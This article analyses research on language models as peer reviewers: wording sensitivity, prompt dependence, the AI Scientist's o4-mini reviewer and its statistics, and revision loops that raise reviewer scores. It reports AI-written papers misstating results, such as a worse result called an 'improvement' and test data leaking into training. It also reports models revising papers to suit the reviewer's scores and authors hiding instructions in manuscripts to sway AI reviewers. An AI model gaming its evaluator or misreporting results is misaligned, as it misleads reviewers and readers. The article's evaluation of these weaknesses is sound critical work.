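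In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the models penalized caution more clearly than they rewarded confident rhetoric, although the researchers describe the effect as a reward for confidence. All six models scored the cautious versions of papers below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges such as "may" and "appears to" to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested this way. Removing emphatic words significantly changed only Claude's scores.

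The cautious versions were also further from normal academic writing. They had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. A reader could reasonably take so many hedges as a sign that the authors doubt their results, so the rewriting may have changed more than style. Human reviewers might react the same way, but none read the rewritten papers.

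Hatzel and colleagues tested whether authors could use a model's reviews to raise their scores. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each of the 984 papers, and the same model edited the paper in response. It repeated this ten times under each of three sets of instructions. The strictest allowed only cosmetic edits. The default instructions neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes, and the most permissive even allowed invented results. For comparison, the model also reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly:

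| | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Default instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edits, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, the figure highlighted in the abstract, but they also rose for 27% with no edits. The edits therefore raised the share of papers that gained by about 9 percentage points and lowered the share that lost by about 6. The effect was stronger for rejected papers, of which 42% gained and 19% lost. Allowing the model to invent results didn't help more, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the new claims contradicted the rest of the paper.

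The edits may have made some papers clearer, in which case a higher score would be fair. A real author also wouldn't know which model or prompt the reviewer was using, and Hatzel and colleagues didn't test whether the gains carried over to other models or to human reviewers.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper's full text, an AI review and the review's score, and had it rewrite the whole paper in one pass. Hatzel and colleagues report that this earlier method could raise scores substantially, but that their own default instructions, adapted from it, had no significant effect. This may be because Hatzel and colleagues removed wording that could encourage deeper changes. The earlier method also let the model add new references.

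Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions in their manuscripts to influence AI reviewers.

### Scores that depend on the prompt

Reviewers' guidelines are an obvious thing to put in a prompt, and Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, tested how much they help. Three models with public weights scored 1,500 papers from ICLR 2024. The models received either no guidelines or those of NeurIPS, ICLR or ACL Rolling Review, the system that Hatzel and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues measured the root mean squared error, a typical distance from the average human score that gives extra weight to large misses. In each pair below, the first figure is for the guidelines as published, and the second is for the same guidelines after ChatGPT had rewritten them as short instructions:

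| Model | No guidelines | NeurIPS | ICLR | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.07 / 3.08 | 2.91 / 2.99 | 3.18 / 2.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 / 3.18 | 2.91 / 3.05 | 3.27 / 3.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 / 3.32 | 2.89 / 3.09 | 3.32 / 3.16 |

Most guidelines helped, but not all, although Li and colleagues conclude that guidelines help consistently. Qwen3-30B-A3B was slightly less accurate with the published ACL guidelines, and with the rewritten NeurIPS ones, than with none. More strikingly, for every model, the NeurIPS guidelines were the best of the three as published but the worst after rewriting.

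Scoring by fixed rules produced even larger errors. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn samples of human reviews into checklists of what makes a paper good or bad. In one condition, the models read a checklist and chose a score freely. In the other, they added a point for each good feature and subtracted one for each bad feature, and Li and colleagues converted the total to a ten-point scale. The error was roughly 3.1–3.7 when models chose freely and 3.9–4.6 when they counted points. The conversion may explain part of the increase, because a paper with half the possible points doesn't necessarily deserve a middling score.

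Even the best result in the table, an error of 2.07, is poor in absolute terms. Giving every paper the overall average score would produce an error of about 1.24 if papers' average scores varied about as much in 2024 as in the ICLR 2026 sample, where their standard deviation was 1.24. The NeurIPS guidelines may therefore have made the models less generous or less harsh overall without helping them tell good papers from bad ones.

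Measured agreement can also be too high if researchers try several prompts and report only the best. Hatzel and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's correlation with human scores averaged 0.246 over five prompts but reached 0.381 with the best one. The correlation between human reviewers was 0.264. The best result alone would suggest that the model clearly agreed with humans more than they agreed with each other, while the average suggests that it agreed slightly less. (Matching each model score with the closest human one also inflates both of the model's figures.) Researchers can avoid the bias from picking the best prompt by choosing a prompt using one set of papers and testing it on another, preferably from a later year.

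### The most serious threat

Machine-written reviews mixed in with the human ones are the biggest threat to claims that a model agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other. They distort measurements of both kinds of agreement, and researchers can't reliably remove them because no detector can determine whether a person or a model thought of a criticism. The other problems are easier to deal with. Researchers can check cutoff dates, find original manuscripts and report every prompt they tried, and using revised papers mostly makes models look worse than they are. The threat is smaller for studies with older human reviews, including the one by Liang and colleagues, and greatest for studies of recent conferences, whose papers current models are least likely to have seen.

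Agreement found in a study can disappear later if the model's scores depend on wording. Suppose a model gives higher scores to confident writing, and authors with strong results usually write more confidently. The model's scores will follow human scores even if it is poor at evaluating the science. If every author then uses a chatbot to make the paper sound confident, confidence no longer distinguishes strong papers from weak ones, and agreement falls. If only some authors do this, the model can score their papers above better ones.

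A model whose scores are close to those of human reviewers on ordinary papers can still favor confident writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original papers were closer to the human average than those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but it also favored confident writing the most consistently. Human reviewers may share some of this preference, in which case agreement would fall less on the rewritten papers. To find out, researchers would have to give the same rewritten papers to both humans and models.

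## How the AI Scientist's automated reviewer works and how it was tested

The AI Scientist is a pipeline of language models that does machine-learning research. It proposes an idea, searches for earlier work, writes and runs the code, writes a paper about the results, and reviews the paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers in Canada and Oxford and released the first version in 2024. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the current version. A preprint of the same work, with the same title but a different author order (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), gives the prompts and test details in a supplement.

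### Why the system needs a reviewer

The pipeline can write papers much faster than people can read them. In 2024 it could produce hundreds in a week, at $10–15 each. Lu and colleagues planned to use the reviews to decide which papers should inspire later ideas, but they generated the ideas without waiting for reviews because that was faster. The developers also use the reviewer to tell whether a change to the pipeline improves its papers, and this became the reviewer's main purpose in 2026.

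Nobody checks most of these grades, so the developers had to show that the reviewer judges papers roughly as people do. They tested it on human-written papers from ICLR.

### From PDF to decision

The reviewer uses the form and guidelines that NeurIPS gives its human reviewers. It runs on o4-mini, a fairly cheap OpenAI model, and works in four steps:

1. A program extracts the text from the paper's PDF, without the figures.
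2. The prompt tells o4-mini that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine-learning venue. It also contains the NeurIPS guidelines and the paper.
3. o4-mini fills in the form. It writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns, marks the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and its confidence, and decides whether to accept. It does this five times.
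4. o4-mini then acts as the area chair. Its instructions are to be critical and cautious, look for consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. It combines the five reviews into one, with a final decision.

o4-mini writes each of the five reviews without access to the others, which is why the developers call them independent. All five use the same prompt, though, and differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. Combining them can reduce this random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, if o4-mini doesn't know that an idea is old, it will probably miss this in all five reviews.

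The published prompt for the last step contains the five reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the "area chair" can't check whether a criticism is true. The reviewer also can't search the literature, so it has to judge novelty from what o4-mini learned in training, and Yamada and colleagues suggest adding a search in future. They also considered giving the reviewer the experiment logs, but left them out because human reviewers normally judge only the finished paper.

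### The 2024 version

The first reviewer used the same form but ran on GPT-4o and cost $0.25 to $0.50 per review. Its prompt included an example of a human review, and GPT-4o could revise each of its reviews up to five times before combining them.

The prompt also told GPT-4o to reject a paper if it was unsure, and it rejected nearly everything. On 500 papers from ICLR 2022, its false accept rate (the share of the conference's rejected papers that it accepted) was only 4%. But its false reject rate (the share of the conference's accepted papers that it rejected) was 76%. Lu and colleagues therefore set aside GPT-4o's own decisions and used its scores, with a cut-off at 6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem and needed a cut-off at 8:

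| | False accept rate | False reject rate | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own decisions | 4% | 76% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, cut-off at 6 | 31% | 39% | 65% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own decisions | 95% | 0% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cut-off at 8 | 20% | 61% | 59% | 65% |

With the cut-off at 6, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for human committees at NeurIPS 2021. The abstract describes its performance as near-human. Its scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.18, as discussed earlier).

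### Choosing the model and the prompt

For the 2026 version, the developers compared several models and prompts. The last column of this table uses their error rates to estimate how many papers each version would accept out of 1,000, if the conference had accepted 350:

| | False accept rate | False reject rate | Papers accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% | 820 |
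| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 65% | 220 |
| o4-mini | 45% | 15% | 590 |
| o4-mini, told to accept when uncertain | 88% | 0% | 920 |
| o4-mini, told to reject when uncertain | 18% | 41% | 320 |
| o4-mini, five reviews combined | 42% | 9% | 590 |

Most of these versions differ more in strictness than in how well they tell good papers from bad ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both judged papers poorly, but one rejected almost all of them and the other accepted almost all.

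Telling o4-mini to reject papers when uncertain raised its plain accuracy from 65% to 74%, and it then accepted roughly as many papers as the conference did. Its balanced accuracy, which reflects how well it separates accepted from rejected papers, barely changed. Yamada and colleagues conclude that neither this instruction nor the other one they tested meaningfully improved o4-mini, which is true of its balanced accuracy but not of its plain accuracy. The developers left the instruction out, and the final reviewer is much more lenient than ICLR.

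The AI Scientist's automated reviewer combines five reviews because only this improved every measure. Combining three gave mixed results. The evidence for using five is thin, because the published error rates are consistent with a sample of only about 100 papers, of which ICLR had accepted about 34. In a sample that size, the fall in the false reject rate from 15% to 9% would be a difference of two papers, and the fall in the false accept rate would be about two more.

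The 2024 tests had given the opposite result. Having GPT-4o revise its reviews raised accuracy by about two percentage points, as did giving it an example of a human review. Combining reviews made little difference. Perhaps o4-mini gains less from revising because it already reasons at length before answering, but with so few papers, chance is an equally good explanation.

Picking the best of many versions probably also inflated the winner's score. The five-review version had a published balanced accuracy of 77% in this comparison, but scored 69% on a much larger set of papers.

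### The 2026 test

The larger test used 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini might have met in training, and about the same number from 2025, after its training cutoff. For comparison, the developers used the second NeurIPS 2021 committee, with the first committee's decisions counted as correct:

| | False accept rate | False reject rate | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
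| Second NeurIPS committee | 17% | 52% | 66% | 73% | 0.49 |
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Rejecting every paper, 2017–2024 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 65% | 0 |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% | 63% | 0.67 |
| Rejecting every paper, 2025 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 56% | 0 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs "on par with human reviewers", and Sakana AI announced that it "matches human performance".

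### Equal balanced accuracy, opposite errors

For the 2017–2024 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and rejected 55% of those that ICLR had rejected, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 69%. The NeurIPS committee had a similar average, accepting 48% of the papers that the other committee accepted and rejecting 83% of those that it rejected. The reviewer errs mostly by accepting too many papers, while the committee errs mostly by rejecting papers that the other committee accepted. On the 2025 papers, the reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of the rejected papers and wrongly rejected 17% of the accepted ones, the reverse of the committee's error rates.

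To see what this means in practice, suppose a conference decides on 1,000 papers and accepts 350, about the same share as in the 2017–2024 sample:

| | Automated reviewer | Committee with the NeurIPS error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, and the conference accepted | 291 | 168 |
| Accepts, but the conference rejected | 292 | 111 |
| Rejects, but the conference accepted | 59 | 182 |
| Rejects, and the conference rejected | 358 | 539 |
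| *Total accepted* | 583 | 279 |

The automated reviewer accepts more than twice as many papers as the committee. Its acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good enough, because it raises the chance that the conference accepted the paper only from 35% to 50%, while the committee's acceptance raises it to 60%. Its rejections are more informative, because the conference accepted only 14% of the papers the automated reviewer rejected, compared with 25% of those the committee rejected.

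The automated reviewer got 649 of the 1,000 decisions right, while rejecting every paper would have got 650 right. The human committees at NeurIPS also did no better than rejecting everything by this measure. On the 2025 papers, where ICLR's acceptances make up 44% of the sample, the reviewer got 63% of decisions right, compared with 56% for rejecting everything.

The opposite errors don't necessarily mean that the automated reviewer is worse at judging papers, because it could be made stricter. If its opinions of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, a higher bar would give it about the same error rates on the 2025 papers as the committee had at NeurIPS. When the developers told o4-mini to reject papers if uncertain, its false accept rate fell to 18%, close to the committee's 17%, and its false reject rate was 41%, compared with the committee's 52%. The difference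 in false reject rates could easily be chance, because the sample had about 34 accepted papers. The claim of similar performance is reasonable for balanced accuracy, but the final reviewer's decisions are much too generous to use as they are.

### Why F1 favours a generous reviewer

The reviewer's clearest win over humans is on F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the reviewer's acceptances that the conference also accepted, and recall is the share of the conference's acceptances that the reviewer also accepted:

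F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example with 1,000 papers, the automated reviewer's precision is 291/583, or 0.50, and its recall is 291/350, or 0.83. Its F1 is therefore 0.62.

F1 gives no direct credit for correctly rejecting a paper, so a reviewer can score well by accepting nearly everything. In the 2024 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, yet its F1 was 0.55, higher than the human score of 0.49.

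F1 also depends on the share of papers the conference accepts, *a*. A reviewer who accepts every paper has a precision of *a* and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2*a*/(1 + *a*). That is 0.42 for the NeurIPS papers, where the first committee accepted 27% of the papers not withdrawn before a decision. It is 0.52 for the earlier ICLR papers and 0.61 for those from 2025. A reviewer who accepted every ICLR paper would therefore also have beaten the human F1 from NeurIPS.

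A fairer comparison estimates how well a human committee would score at ICLR's acceptance rates. The simplest way is to keep the committee's error rates from NeurIPS, which gives an F1 of about 0.53 for the earlier papers and 0.57 for 2025. But a committee with those error rates would accept only 28% and 31% of the papers, respectively, and a real committee at a less selective conference would accept more. The next estimate lets the committee accept as many papers as the conference does. It assumes that committees' opinions follow bell curves and agree as closely as they did at NeurIPS:

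| Share accepted by the conference | Accepting everything | Committee with the NeurIPS error rates | Committee that accepts the same share as the conference | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (2017–2024) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 44% (2025) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The automated reviewer still leads, but by 0.04 to 0.10 rather than the published 0.13 and 0.17. In the 2025 row, a committee with the NeurIPS error rates would have a lower F1 than someone who accepted every paper, which shows that F1 can be a poor measure of judgment.

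### What the statistical tests show

Lu and colleagues describe their results as statistically significant, and the supplement reports two tests. The first compares accuracy after randomly discarding papers until each sample has equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. The difference between the automated reviewer and the humans was not significant for either the earlier papers (69.1% for the automated reviewer and 66.0% for the humans) or the 2025 papers (66.0% and 66.3%).

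Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the automated reviewer and the NeurIPS committee are equally good, but the samples were large enough to rule out a big gap. For 2025, the automated reviewer could be anywhere from about six percentage points worse than the committee to about five points better. That supports calling the two comparable on this measure, if the NeurIPS committee is a suitable standard for ICLR papers.

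The second test found a significant difference. Yamada and colleagues resampled the papers 5,000 times and found that the reviewer's lead on F1 was probably between 0.06 and 0.20 for the earlier papers and between 0.11 and 0.24 for 2025. These intervals account for chance in the sampling of papers, but not for the different acceptance rates. If the human committee accepted the same share of papers as ICLR, the lead would shrink to about 0.06 for the earlier papers and 0.04 for 2025. With margins of error of about 0.07, both leads could then be due to chance. Yamada and colleagues say that the difference between the two sets of papers could explain the higher F1.

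### Whether NeurIPS 2021 is the right human benchmark

Beygelzimer and colleagues report 23% disagreement, which would mean 77% agreement. The human accuracy of 73% is lower because it excludes withdrawn papers, which they counted as agreement. The developers were right to leave these papers out.

The published balanced accuracy of 66% is also slightly imprecise. The counts in the supplement give 65.4%, and the developers calculated balanced accuracy using a random subset of the rejected papers, so the result varies a little depending on which papers are drawn.

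The "human reviewer" in this comparison is a committee, while the automated reviewer has only the text of the paper. If the automated reviewer really equals a committee on balanced accuracy, that is more impressive than equalling one human reviewer, whose opinion would be less stable.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact" because the papers come from different conferences. They argue that no better comparison exists, since ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment with two committees. That is a good reason to use the NeurIPS figures, but it doesn't show that ICLR's committees would agree with each other equally often.

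Huang's simulations, described earlier, give some reason to think they would agree more. The simulations suggest that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of decisions. At an acceptance rate of 35%, that corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 73–78%, above the automated reviewer's 69%. But the same method underestimated disagreement at NeurIPS by about five percentage points. Correcting for that gives 67–73%, which includes the reviewer's 69%. The human benchmark at ICLR could therefore be anywhere from roughly equal to the reviewer's result to well above it.

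The developers could also have compared the model with individual reviewers of the same ICLR papers. Those reviewers' scores are public, so anyone can check how often a single score would have predicted the decision. The comparison would favor the humans, because the area chair read each reviewer's score before deciding. Still, it would have provided a human figure for the same papers, in addition to the one from NeurIPS.

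### Before and after the training cutoff

The reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017–2024 and 66% on papers from 2025. Lu and colleagues say the drop may mean that o4-mini learned some of the earlier decisions in training, but that the effect was minimal at most, because the 2025 result still matches human reviewers' result.

The drop of three percentage points could be chance, because with samples of this size its margin of error is nearly five points. The samples also differed in other ways. Accepted papers made up 35% of the earlier sample and 44% of the 2025 sample, and ICLR's standards and topics have shifted since 2017. The false reject rate was 17% in both periods, so the whole drop came from the reviewer wrongly accepting more papers.

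The 2025 result is the better guide to how the reviewer performs on new papers, because o4-mini can't have learned those decisions in training. Any clues in the final versions of accepted papers, which may name the conference, can't have helped it much, since it still accepted 52% of the rejected papers.

### A test of decisions rather than scores

The tables in both versions of the work also include the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC described earlier. Yamada and colleagues describe it as testing the reviewer at every possible cut-off. But for every model and prompt they tried, the published AUC almost exactly equals the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers judged correctly. An AUC calculated from accept-or-reject decisions alone would equal this average, while one calculated from ten-point scores would normally be higher. The AUC figures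 therefore seem to be based on the decisions alone and add no evidence about the scores.

This matters because the developers compare versions of The AI Scientist by their scores rather than by the decisions. The 2026 test shows that o4-mini can separate accepted papers from rejected ones moderately well, but it doesn't show whether a paper with a score of 4 is better than one with a 3. The best evidence on that is the indirect comparison by Teo and colleagues, described earlier, which found correlations with human scores of 0.33 to 0.54. That comparison used only papers that people had written and submitted to leading conferences.

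## What happens when automated reviewers grade machine-written papers

The developers of The AI Scientist tested their automated reviewer on papers by people, then used it to grade papers by their own system. The error rates from that test may not carry over, for three reasons:

- Machine-written papers may have different faults. When people write clearly and format a paper neatly, they have often been careful with the research too, but a language model can write fluently about any experiment, however bad.
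- The writer and the reviewer may be the same model or closely related ones, so the reviewer may miss the same things the writer missed.
- Developers may use the scores to choose or revise papers. Scores can then rise because the papers suit the reviewer, even if the research is no better.

### Faults in machine-written papers

One paper by The AI Scientist compared five ways of setting a neural network's starting values before training. It concluded that a method called Xavier was the fastest in most tasks, but its own results table shows that another method, orthogonal initialization, was faster in all four:

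| Task | Training steps needed with Xavier | Training steps needed with orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 863 | 837 |
| Subtraction | 2,347 | 1,993 |
| Division | 2,537 | 1,643 |
| Permutations | 5,067 | 4,543 |

The automated reviewer praised this paper's "rigorous empirical analysis" and gave it 3 out of 4 for soundness. It rejected the paper with a 5 out of 10, citing small experiments, thin theory, unclear figures and no discussion of possible harms to society. The rejection was reasonable, but the review didn't mention that the main conclusion was wrong.

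In a paper on image-generation methods, the system reported a 3.3% worse result as an "improvement" and named computer chips it had not used. Part of the network it proposed also didn't work as described. Yamada and colleagues say that the reviewer caught only some of this paper's real shortcomings, because finding them required knowledge of the field. In some language-modelling experiments, the system's code let the model see text it was supposed to predict, which made the results look much better than they were. A reviewer that reads only the finished paper is unlikely to notice such an error.

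The developers had four models write 269 papers with an earlier version of the system, which starts from code supplied by people. The automated reviewer's average score for each model and topic was between 1.1 and 3.4 out of 10, and no paper scored above 5. The reviewer can therefore give machine-written papers low scores and still miss their worst errors.

### Do newer models write better papers?

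Yamada and colleagues used the automated reviewer's scores to argue that The AI Scientist will keep improving as language models do. They ran the system with 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that papers by newer models scored higher. The correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.00001), although each model's average came from only three or six papers.

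Newer models may well do better research, since they write code with fewer errors and can carry out longer tasks. But they also write more polished papers, and the reviewer's scores don't distinguish better research from more polished writing. The developers tested the reviewer's decisions on human-written papers, but not its scores.

The developers' own reading of the 269 earlier papers gives the scores some support, though it was informal and not blind. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best papers, GPT-4o the second best and Llama 3.1 the worst, and they say the scores confirm this. The scores do put Claude first and Llama last, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder both averaged 2.7, and DeepSeek scored higher on two of the three topics.

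The other scaling claim is that papers improve when the system can run more experiments. Yamada and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 experimental attempts and found higher scores with larger budgets. For each budget, the system wrote two papers on each of three ideas, and the automated reviewer scored each paper five times. The error bars were calculated as if these 30 scores were independent, although they come from only six papers. If most of the variation is between papers rather than between repeated reviews of one paper, the error bars should be up to 2.2 times (the square root of five) as wide. Three ideas are also too few to show that the pattern holds for research in general.

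### Three papers at a workshop

The developers also submitted three papers to human reviewers at a 2025 ICLR workshop on negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference, with lower standards for acceptance. This one accepted 70% of submissions. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones.

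One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. The developers' reviewers agreed that one paper was good enough for the workshop and thought none was good enough for the main conference.

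People had chosen these papers from a much larger set. The system had generated 161 ideas, and it made 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 drafts for the three selected ideas. The developers checked that the ideas suited the workshop, that the code ran and tested the right hypothesis, and that the drafts had no broken citations or missing figures. They did not edit the papers. They correctly point out that the system would have written the same three papers without this selection, but one can infer little from the result about its typical paper.

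Three submissions are too few to estimate an acceptance rate, even for selected papers. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, like an average submission, there would be a 22% chance that at most one was accepted. If each had only a 10% chance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 27%.

With its usual prompt, the automated reviewer rated all three papers below conference standard. After the developers adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated only the successful paper above the workshop standard. The match is encouraging, but picking one of the three papers at random would give the same result a third of the time. The evidence would be even weaker if the developers adjusted the prompt after learning the workshop's scores.

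The human reviewers also missed problems in the successful paper. It tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a network solve unfamiliar arithmetic problems, and found that the penalty did not help. When the developers read the code, they found that about 57% of the test problems had also appeared in the training data, so the test partly measured memory. The paper was also unclear about what the penalty applied to. The code applied it to the network's inputs, but the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described it as applying to the network's internal states. A favourable human review is therefore not enough to show that a machine-written paper's experiments are sound.

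### When the writer and reviewer are related

The AI Scientist uses OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and criticise code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write code, and a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 to write the paper. Its reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. If OpenAI's models share preferences or gaps in knowledge, the reviewer will sometimes accept a mistake for the same reason the writing model made it.

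Some evidence suggests that related models judge papers alike. Zhao and colleagues had two OpenAI models and two Google models choose the best quarter of a set of human-written papers. Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. Some pairs from different companies disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the rate expected if both had chosen at random. Whether a paper passes can therefore depend heavily on which company's model reviews it. These results don't show that models favour papers written by related models, though, because the set included no machine-written papers.

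Using another company's model as the reviewer may not prevent shared bias. Bao and colleagues had 26 models propose hypotheses and found no sign that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different companies. All 26 proposed null hypotheses (for example, that one thing has no effect on another) less often than scientists did. If models also undervalue null results when reviewing, a reviewer model from a different company could have the same bias as the model that wrote the paper.

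Researchers could test for favouritism directly by having several models each write papers and review all the others' papers, while human experts score the same papers. A model that favours related models would score their papers higher, relative to the human scores, than papers by unrelated models.

### How models rate machine-generated ideas

The largest comparison of human and model judgments of machine-generated research concerns ideas rather than papers. Bao and colleagues took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted each one's research question and background, removed the original hypotheses, and had language models propose new ones. They asked each preprint's author to rate five of the new hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to pursue each one. After removing careless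 responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

Three models then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. Their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality tested. The best of the three, a version of o4-mini that could search the web, is related to The AI Scientist's reviewer.

The models mostly gave ratings slightly above the middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging them to use extreme ratings increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Bao and colleagues call this a tendency towards the centre. It is not quite the same as leniency, because poor ideas get respectable ratings but excellent ideas don't get much higher ones. Subtracting a point or two from every rating wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't fix Llama's near-constant scores for ICLR papers.

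Their remedy was to train a model on the scientists' ratings. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model with public weights, and showed it pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently. The model gives each idea a score *s*, and the training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert two scores into a probability that the scientist preferred idea A to idea B:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

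Training adjusts the scores so that the scientists' actual preferences become more probable. Bao and colleagues also required a larger gap between the scores when the scientist's two ratings were further apart. They then tested the model on pairs it had not seen:

| Correct choice between two ideas | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
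| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing general-purpose preference model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The o4-mini model may have done worse because it often gave both ideas the same rating, which seems to have counted as a wrong answer. The trained models at least match the 61.0% agreement Bao and colleagues found between human reviewers, but that figure comes from scores for papers, which is a different task.

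Training on human ratings also teaches a model people's biases. The scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. A reviewer trained this way might undervalue unfamiliar ideas. Developers would also need to test it again if they used its scores to guide a system that writes papers, because the system could learn to produce ideas that the reviewer overrates.

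### Revising papers to satisfy a reviewer

Developers can have one model review a paper and another revise it, then repeat the process several times. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built such a system and tried it on 30 human-written ICLR papers, of which 25 had been rejected and five were borderline acceptances. The system could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, but had to keep the paper's central idea. Five rounds of revision cost about $65 per paper.

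Before the revision experiment, the automated reviewer was tested on 650 ICLR papers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.571 with average human scores, and it matched 76.2% of the conference's decisions. In the experiment, the reviewer received only the latest version of each paper, so its earlier scores could not influence it. But the model revising the paper kept all the earlier reviews, including the scores, so it could learn what this reviewer scored highly.

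The guiding reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each paper an average of 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. Vats and colleagues also had Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI reviewing service, score the papers without giving any feedback to the revising model. Its average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65 points, which is more than half the gain in the guiding reviewer's scores.

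Both gains use the best of five revisions, so noise in the scores may inflate them. Vats and colleagues give the guiding reviewer's scores in every round for ten randomly selected papers, which average as follows:

| Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best revision of each paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

For these papers, the best revision scored 1.3 points above the original, but the last scored only 0.5 above. A paper's scores varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If all of that variation were noise, picking the best of five would add about 1.2 points without any real improvement. Much of the reported 1.16-point gain could therefore come from picking the best score.

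Stanford Reviewer's gain may have the same problem, but Vats and colleagues don't make clear how they chose the best revision. If they chose the one that Stanford Reviewer scored highest, the gain is probably too high as well. If they chose the one that the guiding reviewer scored highest, noise in that reviewer's scores would not raise Stanford Reviewer's scores.

There is better evidence that the feedback helped. In a control condition, the revising model got no feedback from the reviewer, only the same general instruction in every round to criticise its own paper. Its papers improved much less. However, only the reviewer that gave the feedback scored the control papers, so this comparison doesn't show whether an independent reviewer would also prefer the papers revised with feedback.

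The guiding reviewer also scored the ten original papers higher than the conference's human reviewers had, averaging 5.3 against 3.9 before any revision. This 1.4-point difference is larger than the whole reported gain. One of the study's charts starts with the human scores and then switches to the guiding reviewer's, which makes the first round of revision look more successful than it was.

Vats and colleagues report that the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments, evidence or writing, but only 2 of 18 concerning novelty or significance. They checked the novelty objections that remained at the end and found that 14 cited specific earlier work. All of the cited papers existed and supported the objections. They did not have people rate the revised papers, so it is unknown whether human reviewers would have scored them higher.

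### Higher scores without new research

Zhao and colleagues had people compare original and revised versions of papers. In the first stage of their system, APRES, a model searched for a set of scoring criteria that predicted how often papers would be cited. The final set had more than 60 criteria, covering qualities such as originality, technical correctness and clarity. In the second stage, a model repeatedly rewrote each paper to raise its average score on these criteria. The model could change only the text. It was told to leave the scientific content alone and was blocked from editing tables.

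The scores rose by about three points for borderline papers and for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. The experiments and results were supposed to stay the same, so nearly all of this large gain must have come from changes in presentation, even though the score includes technical correctness.

Researchers and engineers with machine-learning experience then compared 364 papers with their revisions, without knowing which version was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revision in 287 cases (79%), so the improvement in presentation was noticeable to people. However, the participants did not score the papers on the scale that APRES used, and they could prefer the clearer version of a paper without thinking that the revision had moved it from a rejection to an acceptance.

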